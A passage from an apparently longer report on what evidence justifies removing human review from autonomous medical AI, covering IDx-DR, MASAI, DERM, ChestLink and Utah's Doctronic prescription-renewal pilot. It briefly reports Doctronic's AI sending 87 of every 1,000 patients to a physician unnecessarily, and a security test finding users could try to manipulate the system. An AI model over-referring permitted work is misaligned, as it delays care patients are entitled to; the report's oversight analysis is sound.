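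The fourth criterion depends on what the software is meant to let a professional do, so a maker can satisfy it without measuring how many errors professionals catch. This is a weakness because the physicians who missed two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies were also free to review them. A company may avoid device regulation altogether by keeping a nominal reviewer, but it has to produce evidence for FDA if it openly removes the reviewer. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep nominal reviewers, which is close to what Green warned about.

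EU law has no equivalent exemption. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A notified body has to assess software in any of these classes. The rule doesn't mention whether a clinician reviews the output, so removing the clinician need not change the class, but it does change the use that the manufacturer has to justify to the notified body.

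In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the regulation that would put some software in lower classes. The class affects how much the public can find out, because manufacturers of class III devices have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence and manufacturers of class IIb software do not.

### IDx-DR and its preset pass marks

In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first device that the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It analyses photographs of both eyes for retinal damage from diabetes, which can eventually cause blindness. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it returns one of two results. Either it has detected "more than mild" disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it hasn't and the patient should come back in 12 months. If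 the photographs are too poor, it gives no diagnosis.

The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of the eye disease. Its reference standard was unusually good, because the graders had more information than IDx-DR and were not the clinicians who would use it. According to Healio (2018), certified photographers took stereoscopic photographs, wider than those IDx-DR used, and a separate scan of the central retina. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs on an established severity scale.

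| | Preset pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the system detects) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the system clears) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

IDx-DR missed about 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. Its sensitivity was above the 85% pass mark, but the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly under the mark. If the investigators had required each interval to lie entirely above its pass mark, as in a non-inferiority trial, IDx-DR would have passed on specificity and failed on sensitivity.

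Partway through the trial, the investigators began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity. This could have distorted the results, because the sample no longer resembled ordinary patients. Veeva's *A Multi-center Study to Evaluate Performance of an Automated Device* describes three precautions. The protocol allowed for the change in advance, a statistician who could see neither the AI's results nor the disease grades decided when to make it, and the investigators decided beforehand how to correct the specificity figure.

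Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System* reports that ophthalmologists have averaged between 33% and 73% sensitivity under the same standard. The AI system's 87% is higher, but the comparison is indirect because the trial did not have ophthalmologists examine the same patients. The article also reports that the trial's principal investigator was IDx's founder, which makes the outside reading centre and the masked statistician more important.

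IDx-DR is a weaker precedent for withdrawing human review than it first appears, because it was designed for clinics that don't normally provide eye care. Many patients there might otherwise have had no eye examination, so a test that misses one case in eight can do a lot of good. The trial wouldn't show whether a specialist who already reads every photograph could stop doing so.

Later products have used the same approach. Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that a competitor, AEYE-DS, won clearance for use with a handheld camera after two prospective studies in which its sensitivity was 92% to 93%. IDx did not need new patients to test an update to its own system. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, it ran the new version on images from 850 participants in the original trial and got a sensitivity of 87.7%. Reusing images is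 cheap and allows a direct comparison between versions, but if a company keeps adjusting its system and testing it on the same images, the system may improve on those images without improving on new patients.

### MASAI and the second radiologist

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI to help spot cancers.

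MASAI reduced the number of human readings, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% had a single reader. That means an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. This is a better reference standard than another radiologist's opinion, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss can still be diagnosed later. It is also slow. Recruitment began in April 2021, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity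 comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no fall in the number of cancers detected.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI support narrowly met the investigators' 20% non-inferiority margin. AusDoc's headline, that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, is too strong because the confidence interval includes an increase of 18%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the reduction as non-significant. The trial does support the claim that interval cancers are unlikely to rise by more than a fifth, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women.

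Sensitivity rose from 73.8% with double reading to 80.5% with AI support, a statistically significant difference. Combining the interval cancers with the detection rates in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* shows where the increase comes from. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so they found 80.5%. With double reading, they found 5.0 and missed 1.76, so they found about 74%. Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found rather than the 0.2 fewer missed. If some of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone, the sensitivity figure overstates the benefit. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It is reassuring that they were invasive, but we would also expect small, early cancers if screening were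 finding harmless ones.

MASAI also both removed the second radiologist from most readings and gave the remaining one an AI assistant at once. The assistant may have made up for some cancers that the second radiologist would have caught. This doesn't matter for a hospital that adopts the whole arrangement, but a hospital that removed the second radiologist without giving the first one the AI's help could not rely on the result.

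A different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior to two radiologists. This was a paired study, in which radiologists and AI read the same mammograms, so it is good evidence about what AI can detect but weaker evidence about what would happen if no radiologist saw the images it cleared.

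### DERM and conditional use

About 6% of people whom British GPs refer urgently for suspected skin cancer have it. DERM, an AI system made by Skin Analytics, analyses a photograph that staff take through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without a dermatologist seeing the image. If it labels the lesion as suspected cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the more serious label.

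The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final version, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows its use for three years while the company collects more evidence.

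The evidence that NICE had was mixed. Skin Analytics reported 97% sensitivity for cancer in NHS services. Its data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them had a usable final outcome and a recent version of DERM. Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Study | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM 96.0%, face-to-face dermatologist 93.8% | DERM 45.0%, dermatologist 77.4% |
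| DERM-005 | DERM 94.0%, dermatologist viewing images remotely 97.0% | DERM 73.3%, dermatologist 71.9% |

Neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 tested for equivalence. The confidence intervals for sensitivity overlapped, and NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. That conclusion is correct but much weaker than a finding of non-inferiority. In DERM-005 the interval for DERM ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could easily have missed a substantial difference. The committee was also concerned that in DERM-003 a single dermatologist had provided the reference diagnosis for every lesion that was not biopsied.

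Of the four cases, only DERM has public figures on what a reviewer adds. In some services a second reader, usually a dermatologist, checks the lesions that DERM would discharge. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM's sensitivity is 95%, this check raises it to about 98%. But at two hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges.

Suppose 10,000 people go through DERM and 600 have skin cancer. DERM alone misses 30 of them, and DERM with a second reader misses 12. The reader catches 18 of the 30, or 60%, which is better than most reviewers in the experiments described earlier. NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, or 3,000 people. If the second reader overturns 40% to 50% of those discharges, 1,200 to 1,500 people stay on the urgent pathway so that doctors can find 18 more cancers. Skin Analytics charges £17 for a second read, so the reading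 alone costs about £2,800 per extra cancer found. These figures come from different services and shouldn't carry much weight, but they illustrate the trade-off. The second read may well be worth it for melanoma, which can kill, and less so for slow-growing cancers that the patient's GP would probably refer again.

It isn't clear that dropping the second read saves money overall. NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, estimated that DERM returned £1.10 for every £1 spent, and that this could fall to £1.00 without the second read.

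NICE requires a health professional to review lesions on black or brown skin, because the studies included almost no patients with black or brown skin. Services must also monitor DERM's performance, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't collect the evidence. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for DERM, for example because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles or nails.

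NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025, updated March 2026) requires the company to show how DERM affects workload, costs and waiting, and how accurate it is on black and brown skin. It also calls for data on DERM with and without a reviewer, the comparison that other systems lack. But services can compare themselves with one another or with their own past instead of assigning patients at random, and the plan ranks a direct comparison of accuracy with dermatologists as helpful, not essential. The plan suggests using the national cancer registry, which could reveal cancers in people whom DERM discharged, much as interval cancers did in MASAI.

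Hospitals decide locally when to drop the second read. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises them to consider starting with a second reader and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence". It sets no number of cases or maximum miss rate for making that change. Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyses their images.

The use of DERM is growing quickly. By October 2026 it was live in 18 NHS trusts in south-east England, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, Skin Analytics (2026) announced a European certificate for DERM Zero, which works with a standard smartphone. Studies that used a magnifying lens can't show how accurate this version is, because it receives different images. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK’s most common cancer* (2025),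 the British Association of Dermatologists had asked for stronger regulation and better data.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as "authorised to independently make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight". DERM's class III certificate allows it to work without a second reader, but the NHS still requires or recommends monitoring, consent and the power to withdraw DERM, which are all forms of oversight. A hospital that dropped them because of the certificate would be ignoring NICE's conditions.

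### ChestLink and normal X-rays

ChestLink writes reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. Its Lithuanian maker, Oxipit, obtained a class IIb certificate for it in March 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* states that it works without any involvement from a radiologist. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* quotes the certificate as covering a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device" that analyses chest X-rays and reports on them. This description doesn't mention autonomy, so a hospital should ask for the full statement of intended use.

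Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision. *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes how a hospital introduces it. ChestLink first analyses old images to establish what share it could report. Oxipit's staff and the hospital's radiologists then check its reports on new patients, and it reports alone only after that. This order is sensible, but its value depends on how many errors the radiologists would notice and how few they must find before ChestLink can report alone.

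Independent evidence mostly came after the certificate. Oxipit (2022) publicised a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays, which found a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. ChestLink apparently keeps its miss rate low by clearing only about a third of normal X-rays. To judge how reassuring it is that no critical findings were missed, a hospital needs to know how many X-rays had them. If 100 did, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 3%. Researchers in Copenhagen later tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients because, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, nobody had yet described how such systems perform in a group of patients with well-documented conditions.

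DERM is in class III and ChestLink in class IIb, although a wrongly cleared chest X-ray can also delay a cancer diagnosis. The classes may reflect differences in intended use that aren't public. Even so, ChestLink has less published evidence than DERM, and its maker has no duty to publish a summary of the evidence.

### What made the evidence usable

| | IDx-DR | MASAI | DERM | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
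| Human reading removed | Specialist's reading of eye photographs | Second radiologist, for about 90% of women | Dermatologist's view of lesions labelled benign | Radiologist's report on X-rays labelled normal |
| Main evidence | Prospective trial, 900 patients | Randomised trial, 105,934 women | Two comparative studies and NHS data | Supervised use and studies of stored X-rays |
| Pass mark | 85% sensitivity, 82.5% specificity | At most 20% more interval cancers | No equivalence test | None made public |
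| Cases the AI doesn't settle | Poor images get no result; positives go to a specialist | Highest scores go to two radiologists | Suspicious or ineligible lesions go to a dermatologist | Anything not clearly normal goes to a radiologist |
| Permission | FDA authorisation | The AI was already on sale; the trial supports wider use of this reading arrangement | Class III certificate and conditional NHS use | Class IIb certificate |

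The systems do narrow tasks, and three of them, IDx-DR, DERM and ChestLink, also restrict what the AI can decide alone. These three can reassure a patient without a human, but they cannot start treatment. If one of them raises a false alarm, a specialist sees the patient and can correct it. Nobody sees a false reassurance, so investigators can concentrate on measuring how often the system misses disease. A system that could both refuse and change a prescription would make several kinds of unseen error, and each would need its own limit.

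The IDx-DR and MASAI trials provide stronger evidence than DERM's because they had better reference standards and set a pass mark in advance. IDx-DR was compared with graders who had better images, and MASAI allowed two years for missed cancers to appear. DERM's weaker evidence is a good reason for its approval to be temporary.

Someone also has to be responsible for errors once no clinician signs the result. Michael Abràmoff, IDx's founder, has argued that the makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for how it performs. NHS England's advice on DERM covers consent, second reads and data collection, but doesn't name who is liable if DERM misses a cancer. The accuracy studies can't settle liability, so a hospital has to do so by contract before it removes the human reader.

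These cases may also make autonomous AI look more successful than it is, because regulators seldom publish refusals and companies often withdraw weak applications before a decision. NICE's first draft on DERM is a rare public example of a body declining to support use without more research, and NICE reversed that position within a year.

### Whether the approach works for language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* separates tasks in which AI finds something in an image from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns unstructured information into a diagnosis and a plan. Its strongest evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, which are both image tasks. A general-purpose language model that talks to patients does open-ended reasoning, and much of what made the imaging trials manageable no longer applies.

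One difficulty is that a trial must be larger when the AI has more tasks. IDx-DR detects one disease, and its trial needed 198 people with that disease to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points. For a model that had to recognise 50 conditions equally well, a trial with the same precision would need 9,900 affected patients. Even if every condition were as common as eye disease was in the IDx-DR trial, the new trial would have to enrol about 42,000 patients, and many dangerous conditions are far rarer.

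Developers can avoid this by giving the model a narrow task. A prescription system could use a language model to read requests but allow it only two outputs, "renew" and "send to a doctor", for a short list of drugs. Like ChestLink, it would then decide only the straightforward cases, and investigators could set a maximum acceptable rate of wrong renewals. This seems the most promising way to apply the imaging approach to language models, and nothing about them rules it out.

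The inputs would still be open-ended. A nurse can see that a lesion is under a fingernail and that DERM shouldn't assess it. But if a patient mentions in passing that their ankles have started to swell, the language model itself has to recognise that the renewal is no longer routine. The trial therefore has to include many cases that look routine but aren't, and count how many of them the model fails to pass on.

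Updates to conversational AI are also harder to test. IDx could run its new version on the old photographs because the photographs stay the same whatever the software does. But if a new model asks a patient a different question, the record of the old conversation doesn't contain the answer. Developers can use simulated patients instead, but these may be more cooperative and better informed than real ones.

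MASAI's design might carry over to language models better than IDx-DR's. MASAI counted what happened to the women after screening, so it didn't have to determine whether each reading was right. A health service could randomly assign patients to a language model with or without a doctor's review and count hospital admissions, serious drug reactions and deaths. It wouldn't need to list every possible input in advance. But MASAI took almost five years, and few language models stay in use that long. The service would have to keep one version running for the whole trial, or accept a result averaged over several versions, some of which may have been much worse than others.

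## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

Utah is testing a conversational AI system on a narrow task, renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The system is owned by Doctronic, a health technology company, and the plan is to reduce physicians' review of it in stages. The state has published the contract, its correspondence with critics and its account of later changes, so outsiders can compare the evidence with the decisions it is meant to support.

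### What the state waived

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules for an individual company if the agency that enforces those rules agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, this is the final contract, which the parties signed in October 2025. The state announced the trial in January 2026.

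Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed that, for 12 months, it would not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. It also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the AI, provided they have no direct contact with the patient.

This second promise weakens one of the state's main assurances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells patients that a licensed physician remains responsible and that this physician's licensing standards are "untouched". The agreement protects patients' right to sue, but a physician whose name is on an AI renewal has less to fear from the licensing authority than one who signs an ordinary renewal.

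Utah cannot waive federal law, which still applies under the agreement. Software that issues a prescription itself would normally need the FDA's authorisation, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The trial therefore depends on the FDA not intervening as well as on the state's waiver.

### Which prescriptions the AI can renew

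Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new one or change a dose. It must refer the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having trouble with the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

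The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, although press reports usually give 191. The list excludes controlled substances, but it includes antidepressants, diabetes drugs and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as milder products such as vitamins and hay fever tablets. Physicians and pharmacists who vetted the list for the state had some riskier drugs removed before the launch. The state has since removed two more, flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

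A record of dispensed drugs doesn't show a recent blood test or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the office considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record or arrange a free video appointment. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they refuse.

The office had a reasonable argument. Doctors who cover for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. A strict rule would also shut out some of the people who have no regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites.

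Its other argument is weaker. The office thought full records would add little because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum describes a kidney test as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel. The office seems to have assumed the list was safer than its own clinical advice implied.

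### Three phases without a pass mark

The agreement reduces physicians' review as the number of patients grows.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of referred cases and an annual review of the whole system |

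The order of the phases is sensible, but the trial's rules for moving from one phase to the next are weak. The agreement names measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, and how satisfied patients are. It doesn't set a numerical pass mark for any of them, so physicians agreeing with the AI 80% of the time would be as compatible with its terms as 99%.

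Phase two requires the office's approval, according to its FAQ, so the office can still refuse to let the trial advance, and it might use this power strictly. But without a pass mark, it can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results, which a preset margin is supposed to prevent. The FAQ also says pilots ordinarily have to meet "a numeric agreement rate" before review becomes lighter, but Doctronic's agreement contains no such number.

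MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the signed agreement required review for only the first 250 patients in total. The state later adopted a rule close to the one MedBound Times reported, and each group of drugs now enters phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

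The new rule is a clear improvement. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 cases spread evenly would have given about 28 in each. Even if physicians had found no dangerous errors in a class, the true rate of such errors there could have been as high as 10%, compared with 1.2% after 250 cases without one. Groups of drugs that patients rarely request will also stay under full review for longer.

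The other difference is in phase two, when the agreement requires physicians to review every decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which is based partly on interviews with the company's founders, instead describes a check of 10% of cases in phase two and random sampling in phase three. The state also described full review in phase two in April, and the FAQ's list of changes to the contract doesn't include a smaller sample. Unless the state has amended the contract without listing the change, physicians must review every decision in phase two, and the 10% probably belongs to phase three.

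This difference could determine whether anyone notices a serious fault. If the AI made a dangerous error in one of every 200 renewals, 1,000 renewals would contain about five such errors. A random sample of 100 renewals would have a 61% chance of containing no such errors.

### The evidence offered at entry

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic reported no clinical hallucinations. Experts reviewed the cases where the two diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them.

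None of these cases involved a renewal. Urgent care clinicians have to diagnose a new illness, whereas a clinician renewing a prescription has to check whether anything has changed since the diagnosis to make the drug unsafe or ineffective. A system could be good at recognising a sinus infection and still fail to ask a patient on a blood pressure drug about fainting.

Matching on treatment also appears to have been fairly easy. If the diagnoses matched in about 405 cases and the treatments in 496, the treatments must have matched in around 90 cases where the diagnoses did not. This can happen when different illnesses are treated with the same rest and painkillers. The 99.2% treatment match rate is therefore a poor guide to decisions in which a small difference between patients changes the right answer.

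Even so, the figure seems to have been influential. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce and convinced the founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely. When the state announced the trial, Deseret News (2026) included the 99% match in its key points about the renewal service, where readers could easily have mistaken it for a result about renewals.

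The study was adequate evidence for letting Doctronic begin phase one, but it gives almost no support for the later phases, which have to be justified by the trial's own findings.

### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports them as percentages and describes the sample as small. Converted to counts per 1,000 requests, the results are as follows.

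| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **AI referred the case to a physician** | **280** |
| The physician thought the referral was appropriate | 193 |
| The physician thought it was overly cautious | 87 |

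The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cited the 97% figure and said the results looked "very reasonable".

The 91% figure is the better guide to how the AI compares with one physician. A second physician reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had not approved it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first physicians approved, they would probably have questioned some. The share that two physicians would both have approved is unknown, but it cannot be higher than 91%.

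*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides by the State of Utah for the medical board, claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This claim has the same problem. It may be true, but measuring how often physicians agree with each other would require two opinions on an ordinary mix of cases, and the published figures include a second opinion only on disputed cases.

Agreement with physicians is a weak reference standard, and here the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask, the physician could in good faith make the same mistake as the AI. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the board's chair, Alan Smith, warned in May that patients may leave out parts of their history.

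However, the disagreements are not all errors by the AI. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* explains that in the disputed 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. Many of those patients may have been able to continue the drug safely.

The state's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, gives some reassurance about severity. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians on a published scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". But physicians approved every prescription before it went out, so the lack of incidents doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had acted alone.

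The same page mentions an outside security test that found possible weaknesses when users try to manipulate the system. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. This is reassuring for honest patients, but people who try to deceive the system are not typical users, and some drugs on the list can harm them too.

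If physicians are right that 31% of the referrals were unnecessary, the AI's caution sent 87 of every 1,000 patients to a physician without good reason. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help those patients, but it might also approve renewals for some of the other 193 referred patients, who did need a physician. The tuned system would need new results, because the 91% comes from the more cautious version.

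Seven months into the trial, Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had begun an independent review and that the trial was still in phase one. The review matters because the company's physicians produced all the agreement figures. The original 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office's FAQ already covers the pilots approved that month, but it mentions no result from the review, move to phase two or extension of Doctronic's term.

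### The medical board's demand for suspension

In a letter on 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the trial immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, since the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without reassessment, they warned, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that nobody had told the board about the trial until it was running.

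The state declined the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the AI office also signed, pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their changes. The response also criticised the board for acting outside a public meeting. On 21 May the board unanimously ratified its own letter at a public meeting, although two members explained why they had not signed it.

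The state had the better argument about whether to suspend the trial as it stood in April 2026. Physicians were checking every renewal, so suspension would have prevented little harm, and it would have stopped the collection of evidence. But the board was concerned about letting AI take over a decision that needs clinical judgment, and this concern becomes more serious in phase two, when the patient may take the drug before a physician sees the case. The state responded mainly by describing the current safeguards, and phase two removes one of them.

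The board's claim that each refill requires reassessment also describes good practice more accurately than it describes common practice. If a busy clinic approves renewals without looking at the patient's record, the AI's questions about side effects and interactions could be more thorough than the clinic's review. The trial doesn't compare the AI with ordinary clinics, so it can't show which is more thorough.

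Criticism from the board and others improved the trial. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for others. For the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it wanted the AI to ask about signs of bleeding before each refill, and it wanted patients to see a physician after about 90 days.

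The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. It asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. These requests were important because patients' right to sue is one of the main protections that the waiver left in place.

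In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. By then the office and the board had begun to cooperate. They now have a joint working group that discusses proposals before approval.

The office also takes advice from a wider group, and the state's slides list 12 of its members. They include University of Utah researchers, a clinician from the hospital system Intermountain Health, the head of the state's rural health association, a Stanford professor of health law and a state legislator. Others come from business, including the chief executive of Vega Health, a partner at SpringTide Ventures and the medical director of EBSCO's Dyna AI. Such a group can spot more practical problems than a panel of physicians alone, but its advice isn't a substitute for an independent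 test of the system.

### Later pilots and a 95% threshold

Utah had approved four more health pilots by October 2026. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of a limited set of psychiatric drugs. The three approved in October involve prescription refills by August AI, acne treatment by Nolla Health and pelvic floor therapy by Expect Fitness. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026) notes that these three pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review.

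Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can diagnose acne and start treatment. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it must turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. At first, two independent physicians have to approve every prescription.

Nolla's agreement also sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's lacks. This is real progress because a company can now fail to meet the standard. Before Nolla can apply for review after the event, physicians and the AI must agree in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must not miss any of its automatic exclusions "across hundreds of cases".

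How strict the 95% threshold is depends on how the state counts agreement. Doctronic's results would fail at 91% if only the first physician's view counted, but pass at 97% if either physician's approval were enough. A perfect record on the exclusion test would be based on just 20 cases if only 20 of 400 patients were pregnant, underage or otherwise excluded. The state could fix both problems by defining agreement in advance and including enough test patients whom the AI should turn away.

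### What the published figures would justify

Doctronic's results are good enough to justify continuing phase one. They show that the AI refers many difficult cases and that physicians usually accept its recommendations. They could also support a move to phase two for drugs such as hay fever tablets, if the independent review confirms the figures. Taking these drugs for a month unnecessarily would do little harm to most patients, and a physician who reviewed the case soon afterwards could stop the next refill.

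The results don't justify the same step for blood thinners. If the AI had sent all its recommended renewals straight to pharmacies, they would have included 9% for which the first physician wanted more information and 3% that neither physician found appropriate. For a patient with failing kidneys or signs of bleeding, a check after the drug is dispensed may come too late.

A serious argument for moving faster is that some people who use Doctronic might otherwise run out of their drugs, and a slightly imperfect renewal could be much safer for them than none. The office cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But it acknowledged after three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and phase one already offers patients a renewal without an appointment. The case for dropping the physician's check therefore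 depends on how much delay or cost the check adds, which the published results don't show.

They provide even less support for phase three. At 10,000 renewals a month, an AI that made one dangerous error per 1,000 renewals would make ten a month, and a 5% sample would contain one of them every two months on average. Before accepting that level of review, the state should have independent physicians check a random sample of renewals against the patients' full records. It should also compare hospital admissions and serious drug reactions with those of similar patients whose own clinics renewed the same drugs.

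## The evidence financial supervisors expect

A bank that wants to stop checking its automated loan refusals usually doesn't need its supervisor's permission. Financial supervisors mostly license the firm and let it choose its own models, whereas the FDA authorises a medical device before sale and Utah's AI office decides when Doctronic may move to the next phase. Banks in the EU and UK do need approval for the models they use to calculate how much capital they must hold. But a supervisor may first examine a lending model years after the bank began using it, or never. The bank therefore has to hold evidence that its controls are sufficient, in case an examiner asks.

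This lets a bank change its processes gradually and learn from its own data. But the bank saves money by cutting review, and it also decides, at least at first, whether the evidence is good enough. In finance, the main safeguard against this conflict of interest is to have other people in the bank look for faults in the model.

### Independent validation and effective challenge

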